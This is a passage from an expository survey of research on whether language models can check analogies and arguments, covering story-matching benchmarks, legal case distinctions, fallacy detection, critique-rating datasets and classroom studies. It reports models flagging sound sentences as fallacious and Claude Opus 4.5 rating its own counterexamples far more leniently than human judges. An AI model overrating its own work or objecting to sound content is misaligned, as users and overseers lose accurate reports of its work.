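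McGovern and colleagues reproduce a matching pair of stories that share a lesson but little else. In one, someone looks back tearfully on the struggle of starting a business but has no regrets, because it made them better. In the other, a young presenter in a village grows stronger with each setback.

Sourati and colleagues varied whether the correct story and the wrong one resembled the original in characters, actions, places and so on:

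| What resembles the original on the surface | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct story | 94% | 99% |
| Both stories | 93% | 97% |
| Neither story | 57% | 97% |
| Only the wrong story | 29% | 91% |

Guessing would score 50%, so in the last row the resemblance misled GPT-4. A simpler program that compared only the stories' general similarity in meaning scored 1% there. In some of its errors, GPT-4 wrote an explanation that supported the correct story but chose the other one.

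The last row would be weak evidence without the others, because a solver could score well on it by always choosing the less similar story. UnifiedQA-11B, an older question-answering model, got 75% on it but did much worse than GPT-4 when the correct story was the similar one. A shared proverb is also a loose test of shared structure, since two stories can illustrate "no pain, no gain" through very different chains of events.

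Lewis and Mitchell used 18 older story problems that control the chain of events more closely. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The correct match is about Cindy, who suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to check, and can't afford them. In the wrong match, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring.

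Both versions have the same girl, records and lack of money. Cindy's low opinion of the records makes her curious in the correct version but seems to be sour grapes in the wrong one. This comes close to a critical difference, because the causes change while most surface details stay the same.

GPT-4 chose the correct story 86% of the time and people 78%, but the order of the answers affected GPT-4 and not people. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 of 18 when it came second. A test of analogy-checking that always put the sound analogy first would not have revealed this weakness.

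These results are also old. In 2026 McGovern and colleagues returned to the proverb stories and reported that the three-story format was trivially easy in preliminary experiments. They asked models to score 20 candidate stories for each original. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a true match above a false one about 89% of the time, while small Llama models did no better than chance. McGovern and colleagues don't report separate results for misleading lookalikes, so it isn't clear how far the stronger models have overcome GPT-4's problem with them.

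### Looking inside a model

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to identify the relation or identified it but didn't use it. Researchers can investigate this with probing, which the sermon study also used, and with *patching*.

A probe can show that a model's internal activity contains a piece of information, but the model may not use it. In patching, researchers copy activity from one point in the model's processing into another and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activity can affect the answer.

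Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used both methods on small open models. A typical prompt was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the relation is "author of" and the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems where the model could name both authors when asked directly, so the failures they studied weren't due to missing facts. They also dropped any problem the model could solve without the first pair.

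To find out what information the model had computed at each word, the researchers used a form of patching that copies the model's activity into a second prompt and gets the model to describe it in words. The activity at "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" contained information about the writer and the book in both successful and failed analogies, but the relation "author of" was missing much more often in the failures.

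Lee and colleagues then tried two repairs:

1. They replaced the first pair with another pair that had the same relation and had led to a correct answer elsewhere. This fixed 32% to 38% of the failures, depending on the model. In these cases the model had probably failed to get the relation from the original pair.
2. For the remaining failures, they copied the activity at the second item of the pair (such as "Jane Austen") into the word "as", which links the two halves. This fixed another 26% to 38% of what remained. Here the model seems to have had the information it needed but hadn't passed it on.

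Together the repairs fixed between 50% and 62% of failures. The 62% figure is somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers, the successive stages of a model's processing, and reported the best one. The experiment covered only three relations, but it suggests that finding a relation and applying it are separate steps. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, for people, finding the relation is hard and applying it is fairly easy.

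Lee and colleagues did not test arguments, but if something similar happens in longer arguments, a model could know that databases never run bound values as code and still call the fix "only partial", because that knowledge did not affect its conclusion.

One experiment probed models as they read stories. In the middle layers of one Qwen model, the probe could tell a true analogy from a lookalike about 83% of the time. The lookalikes shared many nouns with the original story and the true analogies shared few, so the probe could have done well just by detecting repeated words. That is a simpler explanation than an internal detector for bad analogies.

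McGovern and colleagues' story test makes that explanation more plausible. They included lookalikes among both the matches and the non-matches, so shared words were much less useful for telling them apart. Their probe of Llama models scored only about 0.35 out of 1 at ranking the stories, the same as the models' own answers. The two studies used different models and stories, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the 83% result doesn't show that models already recognise false analogies internally and only need encouragement to report them.

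### Why completing an analogy isn't checking it

The letter, word and story tests always contain an analogy that works, and the solver has to complete it or pick it out from two or more candidates. "This comparison doesn't carry over" is never the right answer, so a model that accepted every comparison without question would not lose marks.

GPT-4 with code sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain, and Webb and colleagues reran the problem until it gave an answer. That was reasonable for studying how well models complete analogies, but the refusals would have been some of the most interesting data in a study of how models check them.

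The code that GPT-4 wrote for `k w b f` shows how completion can go wrong. It finds the last letter's position in the alphabet, adds two, and looks up the letter there, wrapping around to the start if the count runs past the end. If the string had been `i c s e`, the rule would have no answer, because `e` is the last letter of the shuffled alphabet. The program would still return `i c s y`.

Going back to the start would be right for days of the week, but the puzzle doesn't specify that this alphabet is circular. Lewis and Mitchell avoided the issue in their comprehension checks by never asking for the letter after the last one. To test whether a model checks that a rule applies, researchers would need to include such cases along with ordinary ones where the rule works.

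The lock argument fails in the same way. The obvious completion is "only partial", and a model that is very good at completing analogies will easily produce it. To check the argument, the model must also reject that completion if it is wrong.

### Finding the differences that matter in a legal case

Lawyers routinely reject analogies. In common-law systems, such as the US system, courts generally follow earlier decisions in similar cases, called *precedents*. If a precedent favours one side, the other side tries to *distinguish* it by finding a difference between the cases that justifies another outcome.

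Researchers in AI and law have been modelling this process for decades. Kevin Ashley's HYPO system, which he described in 1991, represented each case as a set of *factors*, standard facts that favour either the plaintiff or the defendant. In the later CATO system, Vincent Aleven and Ashley arranged the factors in a hierarchy that linked them to broader legal questions. People had to enter all this knowledge by hand.

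In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2026), Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, including Ashley, turned CATO's method into a test for language models. They illustrate it with two invented trade secret disputes.

In the current case, a company is suing a former employee for taking its secrets. There are three factors:

- The company had no security measures, which favours the employee.
- The company had signed an agreement waiving confidentiality, which also favours the employee.
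- The employee knew the information was confidential, which favours the company.

In the precedent, another company sued a former employee and lost. The only factor in that case was that the company had no security measures. The employee's lawyer in the current case argues that this company should lose too.

The cases differ in two ways, but only the employee's knowledge is a *distinction*, meaning a difference that could weaken the comparison. That knowledge helps the company, and the company in the precedent had no such help. The waiver doesn't weaken the comparison, because it makes the employee's position even stronger than that of the employee who won.

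The next step is to ask whether the distinction matters. The employee's knowledge is evidence of notice that the information was secret, which supports the claim that the two sides had a confidential relationship. The losing company in the precedent had no support on either point. The company's lawyer in the current case can therefore *emphasise* the distinction by arguing that the precedent lacked something important that is present here.

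The employee's lawyer could *downplay* it by showing that another fact gave the losing company similar support, but there is no such fact here. A distinction that one side can emphasise and the other can't downplay is *significant*, so the employee's knowledge is a good reason not to follow the precedent.

Now suppose the employee in the precedent had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The company in that case would also have had evidence of a confidential relationship, and it lost anyway. The employee's lawyer could then downplay the distinction, and it would no longer count as significant.

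The theories of analogy discussed earlier barely cover this last step. A difference may look critical until the checker notices that something else in the other case serves the same function. A model that doesn't look for such substitutes will flag differences that don't break the analogy.

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 items for each of three tasks, each item with four factors. A conventional program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules. The models received the definitions, a procedure to follow, a worked example and, for the second and third tasks, a diagram of the hierarchy.

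| Model | List all distinctions | Analyse one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Every model could list the distinctions perfectly, so listing them demonstrates very little. Picking out the distinctions that mattered was far harder. The non-reasoning model never succeeded, but most models used more reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones.

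In the third task, a model got credit only if its list matched the correct one exactly, so a single omission or extra item counted as complete failure. Qwen could therefore have scored 34% even if it judged most of the distinctions correctly. For example, if two cases have four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 79% of the time, it will get all four right only about 39% of the time (0.79⁴), assuming its errors are independent.

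Strict scoring explains GPT-5's result less easily. By the same calculation, a model that is right 92% of the time should get all four distinctions right in 72% of cases. With eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have, it should get them all right in about 51%, but GPT-5 scored 23%. The distinctions in the second task may have been easier, or GPT-5 may have had trouble tracking several at once. Without partial scores, it is unclear whether models more often missed significant distinctions or reported insignificant ones.

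Zhang and colleagues describe one false alarm. In the current case, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's and that this helped the plaintiff. It then classified the distinction as significant because it found no similar support in the precedent. It had not checked for a substitute, and the precedent contained one. The defendant there had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported the plaintiff on the same legal issue by another route in the diagram.

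These models date from mid-2025, and the letter-string results show how quickly such scores can rise, so a model from late 2026 could probably score higher than 34%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test lawyers, so there is no human score for comparison. The models also only had to list significant distinctions, not decide who should win, so the test measures whether a model can find where an analogy breaks down but not whether it changes its conclusion as a result.

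The test does help answer Norton's objection that judging an analogy depends on facts about its subject, which no general method can supply. Zhang and colleagues supplied the relevant facts and the connections between them, and the models still made mistakes. Following the procedure is therefore a separate skill from knowing the facts, and training might improve it. A model checking the lock analogy would need that skill too, but would also have to work out the connections without a diagram.

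## Studies of how well models judge arguments

Ordinary arguments don't come with a diagram, and no program can tell from fixed rules whether they are good. To test how well models judge such arguments, researchers need another source of correct answers. Some collect arguments with a known type of flaw, and others ask experts to rate arguments.

### Naming a fallacy

A *fallacy* is a common pattern of bad argument. Textbooks list dozens, including *false analogy*, in which someone concludes that two things share one feature just because they share another.

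*Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 502 joke posts from Reddit, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?" Two of the researchers labelled each post with one or more of 14 fallacies. To measure false alarms, the team added 502 logically sound sentences from ordinary web pages.

The models caught almost all of the fallacies, but they also objected to many of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for instance, flagged the advice that beginners should start on a flat board as too general. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, raised more false alarms than DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answer directly. Xu and colleagues think the reasoning models overanalyse. They also suspect that a model looking for fallacies tends to treat a sentence as though it must contain one.

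The pattern wasn't uniform, since the reasoning model o3-mini came third overall, within 5% of the leader. That ranking used F1, which combines the share of fallacies a model catches with the share of its objections that are right. F1 is forgiving here because a program that called all 1,004 sentences fallacious would catch every fallacy and be right half the time, for an F1 of 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67 out of 1.

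False analogy was one of the easier fallacies for the models to identify. They identified between 60% and 75% of the false analogies in the Reddit posts, and between 65% and 100% of 20 new ones that the researchers generated from a logical rule. The two lowest scores on the new set came from reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, although o3-mini, another reasoning model, got all 20 right.

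These figures don't measure how often models wrongly flag sound analogies. A model could list several fallacies for each sentence and get credit if the right one was on the list, so a model that answered "false analogy" every time would have scored 100%. The researchers also didn't deliberately include analogies among their sound sentences.

The rule behind the 20 new sentences shows why naming a fallacy is easier than locating a critical difference. Under this rule, two things share one property, but the first has a further property that the second lacks. In the researchers' example, "kid" and "kidney" both contain the word "kid", and a kid grows into an adult, so a kidney should grow into an "adult-ney".

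The conclusion about kidneys is obviously false, so a model can reject the argument without identifying why the comparison fails, then call it a false analogy because it contains a comparison. A model can't reject the lock argument this way, because its conclusion, that the fix is only partial, sounds reasonable. Grading only the label also gives the same mark to a model that answers "false analogy, because locks are made of metal" and one that explains how a database treats bound values.

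The rule would also miss the case where a visitor chooses the table name. Parameterised queries can't end injection in that case, so the second thing does have the further property, but the comparison with a lock gives the wrong reason for it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a correct label doesn't show that a model understands the mistake, and they leave testing explanations to later work.

### Holding out against a bad argument

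A model that can name a fallacy when asked to look for one might still fall for it in conversation. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built a test called LoFa to find out. It contains 1,952 factual questions and, for nearly all of them, ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer. One question asks for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen, and the arguments try to persuade the model that it is silicon. Each trial has three steps:

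1. Ask the question, and continue only if the model answers correctly.
2. State the false claim without any argument, and stop if the model accepts it.
3. Give a fallacious argument for the claim and ask the question again. Do this up to three times, or until the model gives the wrong answer.

The score is the share of surviving trials in which the model still hasn't switched after the third argument. An answer that expresses uncertainty counts as holding out. The smallest Llama 3.1 model averaged about 60%, the largest 77%, GPT-4 84% and DeepSeek-V3 89%. Equivocation (using a word in two senses) was especially effective against the Llama models, and the largest held out against it only 29% of the time. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score by 7 to 13 points against most fallacies on one set of questions, but slightly lowered it against appeals to authority.

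All of these models are old by late 2026. The ten fallacies don't include false analogy. The closest is probably equivocation, since a word like "protection" can mean one thing for a lock and another for a query.

It is also hard to tell whether the fallacies persuaded the models, because the arguments contain invented facts as well. A model that changed its position may have reasoned well from false evidence. Shen and colleagues would have needed to put the same invented facts into well-formed arguments to separate the two effects. A model that never changed its position would also score 100%, but it would be no use for checking analogies, because a checker has to drop a conclusion when someone raises a good objection and keep it when the objection is bad.

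### The Counterexample Game

A model that checks its own analogies must both raise objections and judge them. Philosophers play a game that uses both skills. One player defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a model then described a counterexample, a second copy revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. The rules barred revisions that simply listed exceptions, made the definition trivial or switched to a different concept.

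A counterexample succeeds if it describes something that the definition wrongly includes or wrongly leaves out. It fails if the definition already classifies the case correctly, or if the case is too confused or unrealistic to count.

For instance, one definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying it, which everyone accepted because poker is still a game. Another definition required neighbours to live close to each other. The model offered a rural family whose nearest neighbours are two miles away, but everyone rejected this counterexample because two miles can be close in the countryside.

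The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, had produced while playing against itself. On average, they judged 32% of the counterexamples valid. Opus 4.5 judged 60% of the same set valid.

With five people and 60 counterexamples, there are 300 human verdicts to set beside the model's. The totals that Drucker and Mahowald report imply this breakdown:

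| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

People agreed with 90% of Opus 4.5's rejections of counterexamples but with fewer than half of its acceptances, so only its rejections were reliable.

One counterexample to a definition of *game* involved children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, so the definition was right to exclude it. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, claiming that developmental psychologists and game theorists all count make-believe as a game.

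Any two human judges agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, so some of the model's acceptances may be defensible. But ordinary differences of opinion wouldn't lean 96 to 12 in one direction. Opus 4.5 had also written the counterexamples, and it may have been lenient with its own work.

The counterexamples got worse as the games went on. Opus 4.5 judged 69% of its own first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in the second half of a ten-round game. In longer games between three other models, the valid share fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after the second round. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made no real difference. Since Opus 4.5 accepts about twice as many counterexamples as people do, Drucker and Mahowald treat its validity figures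 as upper limits.

They suggest that the models may have been repairing "phantom problems", faults the definition never had. The same could easily happen with analogies. Like the objection about the neighbours two miles away, "Locks are made of metal" is true but irrelevant. A model that accepted it would weaken a sound comparison, and a model that had to find a fault in every round would soon add so many caveats that the comparison became hard to follow.

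### Seven scores for a critique

"Valid" and "invalid" are crude verdicts, since an objection can weaken an argument without refuting it. Cooper and colleagues had experts grade critiques more finely for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), the dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia example.

The original version, from September 2025, has 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers had models produce a large number, had the best available judge models score them all, and picked many of those on which the judges disagreed.

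The dataset is based on the idea that people can agree about an argument without agreeing about its conclusion. For example, philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to somebody who has limited the theory to finite cases.

An expert gives each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Here they are for the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, the one that finds an "ought" in the premise about what she believes:

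| Dimension | What it measures | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
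| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Claude Opus 4 matched the experts exactly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. A reader can score these four without working out whether the objection succeeds. The model misjudged only strength and correctness, and that error carried over into the overall score.

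Opus 4 justified its 0.9 by writing that the premise "smuggles in normative content", which it called a well-known fallacy. It named a familiar kind of mistake without checking that the argument contained it, much as Claude 3.7 did with the advice about flat boards.

### Multiplying centrality by strength

The product of centrality and strength measures how much of the position a critique refutes. In an example from the rubric, the experts' written guide, a position says that X has a 50% chance of being true, that Y independently has a 50% chance, and that either would be enough to make Z true. The chance of Z is then 75%. A critique that completely refutes X lowers it to 50%, a loss of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3, its strength is 1 and the product is 1/3. If the critique had only halved the reader's confidence in X, its strength would have been 0.5 and the product about 1/6.

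Cooper and colleagues compare raters on the product of centrality and strength because two careful people can divide the same judgement differently between the two. For example, one critique of the lock argument is "Locks are made of metal and queries are made of text." One rater might say that it attacks the comparison as a whole, on which everything depends, but does nothing to weaken it, so the centrality is 1 and the strength is 0. Another might say that it attacks only the idea that locks and queries are made of the same stuff. The critique refutes that idea completely, but the argument never used it, so the centrality is 0 and the strength is 1. Both raters' scores have a product of 0.

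The critique "Enough force opens any lock, but no text makes a bound value run as code" successfully attacks the one similarity that the conclusion depends on, so the product is close to 1. These scores are illustrations, not expert ratings, but they suggest that the product is a reasonable measure of whether a difference is harmless or critical.

Other parts of the rubric also suit analogies. Very generic points get little or no strength, so "no analogy is perfect" would score about 0. An objection that identifies a difference narrowing the conclusion, such as Walton's that Thomson's violinist covers only some pregnancies, should score in the middle. If the comparison merely illustrates a point that has other support, an attack on the comparison has low centrality.

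The rubric also covers arguments that have a true conclusion but bad support. When the position is an argument, the scores measure how much of that argument's support the critique removes, so the critique of the lock would still score well in the table-name case.

A high score for a critique doesn't show that the model would revise its own answer, so the rubric covers finding and reporting a critical difference but not changing the conclusion, as the model should then do. Cooper and colleagues also haven't published a separate score for analogies. A model's result on LMCA is evidence of how well it judges conceptual arguments in general, and analogies might be easier or harder to judge.

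### How far the experts agree

A model can't learn anything from experts who score critiques at random, so Cooper and colleagues measured how much raters agreed. Four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a score only for a reason about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

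The researchers measured distance as a weighted average of the gaps between scores on each dimension, where 0 means identical scores. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, was 0.169 away. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read the position or the critique differently, or had different ideas about how much detail a refutation needs. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

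Three large disagreements remained, one of them about an argument from a comparison. The position was that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compared somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree. Four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, because they differed over how compelling they found the comparison. This is only one case, but it suggests that experts may agree less about critiques that depend on how compelling a comparison feels than about critiques that rely on a fact, such as how a database treats bound values.

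The agreement study also covers only a small part of the data. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and was the only rater for most of them, so a model that scores well has mostly learned to predict one careful person's judgement.

Recognisable writing styles are another problem. The dataset's model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The researchers hid the source of each critique from the raters but admit that the source was often obvious anyway. They suspect that a model could do well just by picking up on these patterns. A test of analogy-checking would have the same weakness if people wrote all the good objections and models wrote all the bad ones.

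### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests into a single score out of 100. LMCA makes up 60% of the index.

Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. Many involve situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where the model is dealing with copies of itself.

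Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Random guessing scores about 0. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would reach only about 85. This limits the whole index to about 91, which is 60% of 85 plus the full 40 points for the other two tests.

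Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Since ACCoRD and DTBench together contribute at most 40 points, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models were still well below the ceiling on that test. They found that index scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and they loosely expect LMCA to stop separating the best models around August 2027. Newer models have come out since, so the gap to the ceiling may already be smaller.

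A model's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores even if the model still accepts bad objections. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to every critique that the experts score at 0, and 1 to every critique they score at 1. Its correlation with the experts would be perfect, although it rates worthless critiques as serious problems. A model checking its own analogy has to decide whether an objection is good enough to act on, so the level of its scores matters as well as their order.

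In 2025, models were poor at judging how high a critique should score. The average critique scored a little over 0.3, and a program that gave every critique that score would have had a smaller squared error than all but a few of the leading models. Including rated examples in the prompt prevented some bad mistakes, but longer reasoning made little difference. The Qwen judge's scores suggest that training can correct much of the overrating.

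LMCA can also measure how well a model writes critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position in the dataset, and a second model scores it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of the existing critiques. Cooper and colleagues describe these scores as fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include them yet. A similar set-up might work for a model that has to find the critical difference in an analogy on its own.

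### Choosing between research proposals

Models do worse when they have to judge a whole plan. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals to answer questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

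At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

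Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually get between 40% and 60% right, so this result is only narrowly better than chance. The other models scored within that range, including Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index the same month. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning, but most of the other models the researchers examined didn't improve consistently with more reasoning.

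Two of the models' weaknesses would also matter for analogies. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points, much as GPT-4's choice between the stories about Cindy depended on which one came first. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

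A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Each researcher spent 150 minutes on 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal including discussion. The models wrote fairly little and apparently couldn't search the web. On this view, the test compares first impressions, and careful judgements might be different.

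Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 already chose correctly 69% of the time. They also warn that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which models are better.

Models do much better at research decisions when they can see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models a fixed research problem and let them design one experiment after another while a separate program ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score.

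Some analogies offer that kind of feedback. A model could test the lock comparison by sending hostile text to a test database as a bound value. A few failed attacks wouldn't prove the protection complete, but one successful attack would show that it isn't. No such experiment can settle whether an advanced AI is more like a chimpanzee or a golden retriever, so a model would have to rely on the kind of judgement that LMCA and TASTE are meant to measure.

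## What happens when people use analogies written by models

Experts who rate arguments look for faults, but a student who asks a model to explain nuclear fission usually doesn't, and may know too little about fission to find any. If the model's analogy breaks down and nobody points it out, the student can learn something false or become too sure of something they only half understand.

### Students working alone

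Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, studied this at a Chinese high school. They took ten concepts from physics and biology textbooks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three analogies for each. Three of the researchers checked all 30 and judged 16 correct. The other 14 contained these errors, and some had more than one:

| Error | What goes wrong | Analogies affected |
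|---|---|---|
| Paradoxical object | The familiar things behave in a way that defies physics or common sense | 8 |
| Inappropriate analogy | The comparison misrepresents the concept | 7 |
| Object confusion | One object plays different roles at different points | 7 |
| Contradiction | The text contradicts itself | 1 |

The lock argument would count as an inappropriate analogy. When an analogy uses a paradoxical object, the fault is in the source, so a checker that looked only at how well the comparison fits the target could miss it.

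The researchers then added four rules to the prompt, including one against forcing similarities that don't exist. GPT-4o again got 16 out of 30 right, and the number of inappropriate analogies stayed at seven. When it picked the best of its three attempts for each concept, its choices were sound for all five biology concepts but only one of the five physics concepts. Of the other physics choices, three were wrong and one was an example rather than an analogy.

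For the classroom test, Shao and colleagues chose four concepts that the students hadn't studied. The analogies for the immune response, blood sugar regulation and wave-particle duality were sound, though the last required students to imagine things that don't exist. The analogy for nuclear fission and fusion was wrong. All 49 students got the textbook explanations, and a random half also got the analogies, printed before the explanations. The students answered 20 multiple-choice questions, five per concept, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 44 of the students' tests, 22 from each group.

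In biology, the students with analogies gave more correct answers (p = 0.042, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time). In physics, the groups did not clearly differ. The analogy group did not outscore the textbook group on any of the five fission questions, although some of its members had noticed that the analogy was wrong.

Students' confidence rose in both subjects, whether or not their accuracy did. It rose most clearly for wave-particle duality, where the analogy made no significant difference to accuracy. In both groups, students' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

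Even a sound analogy seems to have misled some students. The textbook explained that certain cells, such as B cells, recognise foreign substances, and that plasma cells then release antibodies against them. GPT-4o's analogy covered the plasma cells but left out the recognition step. On one question, students who had read the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those who hadn't. Some of them seem to have concluded that plasma cells do the recognising. Two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear. Checking the analogy line by line for false statements would not have caught the omission, because everything it said was sound.

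Each group had only 22 students, so a difference of 27 percentage points is six students. Shao and colleagues also made around fifty comparisons, so two or three would probably fall below the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The only wrong analogy was in physics, where students said the textbook explanations were short enough to understand without help, so the test can't separate the effect of a bad analogy from the effect of the subject. A model from late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but students may still stop reading once an analogy makes things seem clear.

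Analogies written by people can inflate confidence too. In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (2025), Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley showed 61 students 37 short statements about geology. Half the students saw versions with a brief analogy added, such as magma rising through rock "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing". Those students rated their likely understanding at 3.45 out of 5 on average, against 2.96 for students who saw no analogies.

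In a second experiment, the researchers put the same sentences into passages of about a thousand words and tested 54 other students. This time the analogies didn't raise confidence. They didn't improve test scores either, and on two of the six topics scores were lower with them, though the differences were only borderline statistically significant. Chatbot answers are often closer in length to the short statements than to the long passages, so the first result may be more relevant.

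Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, asked 83 students to predict their scores on tests about five science texts. Among those who read texts with analogies, students who based their predictions on superficial signs, such as how interesting a text was, were worse at telling which texts they had understood than students who had tried to explain the ideas to themselves.

### Classes where a teacher corrects the analogy

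In the second part of the Chinese study, teachers chose which analogies to give the students. Over one week, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught three lessons to each of two classes of 25 students. One class got analogies from GPT-4o and the other had ordinary lessons.

The teachers used only six of the 13 analogies they were offered, and changed three of those. Some changes only made the comparison more familiar, as when the physics teacher replaced the pieces of a jigsaw with the pixels on a screen. Other changes addressed a point where the analogy broke down. GPT-4o had compared catalysis, in which a protein speeds up a reaction, to a high-speed lift. The biology teacher dropped this comparison because lifts carry things, which is a different job that proteins do.

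The same teacher rejected a comparison between mixing building materials and the reaction that links amino acids into a protein, because it missed the essence of the reaction. Each new link releases a water molecule, and mixing materials has no equivalent step. The teacher instead compared the reaction to knocking down the walls between classrooms. Joining three classrooms means removing two walls, just as joining three amino acids removes two water molecules.

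The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework. He attributed the difference to the two hardest questions, on which the other class had confused average velocity with instantaneous velocity. The class with analogies had learned to think of average velocity as a film and instantaneous velocity as a snapshot. The biology teacher saw better written summaries of what proteins do, but no clear difference on simpler material.

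That is encouraging, but there were only two classes, and both teachers knew which was which. No class heard the uncorrected analogies, so the comparison cannot show how much the corrections helped. The lessons may have gone better simply because they contained vivid comparisons.

Shao and colleagues later built a tool that generates analogies for teachers. Six teachers tried it for a week and generated 141 analogies in total. Depending on the teacher, 40% to 80% were worth keeping, either to use or as a starting point. The biology teacher kept some bad ones so that students could practise finding the mistakes.

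### Telling students where the analogy breaks down

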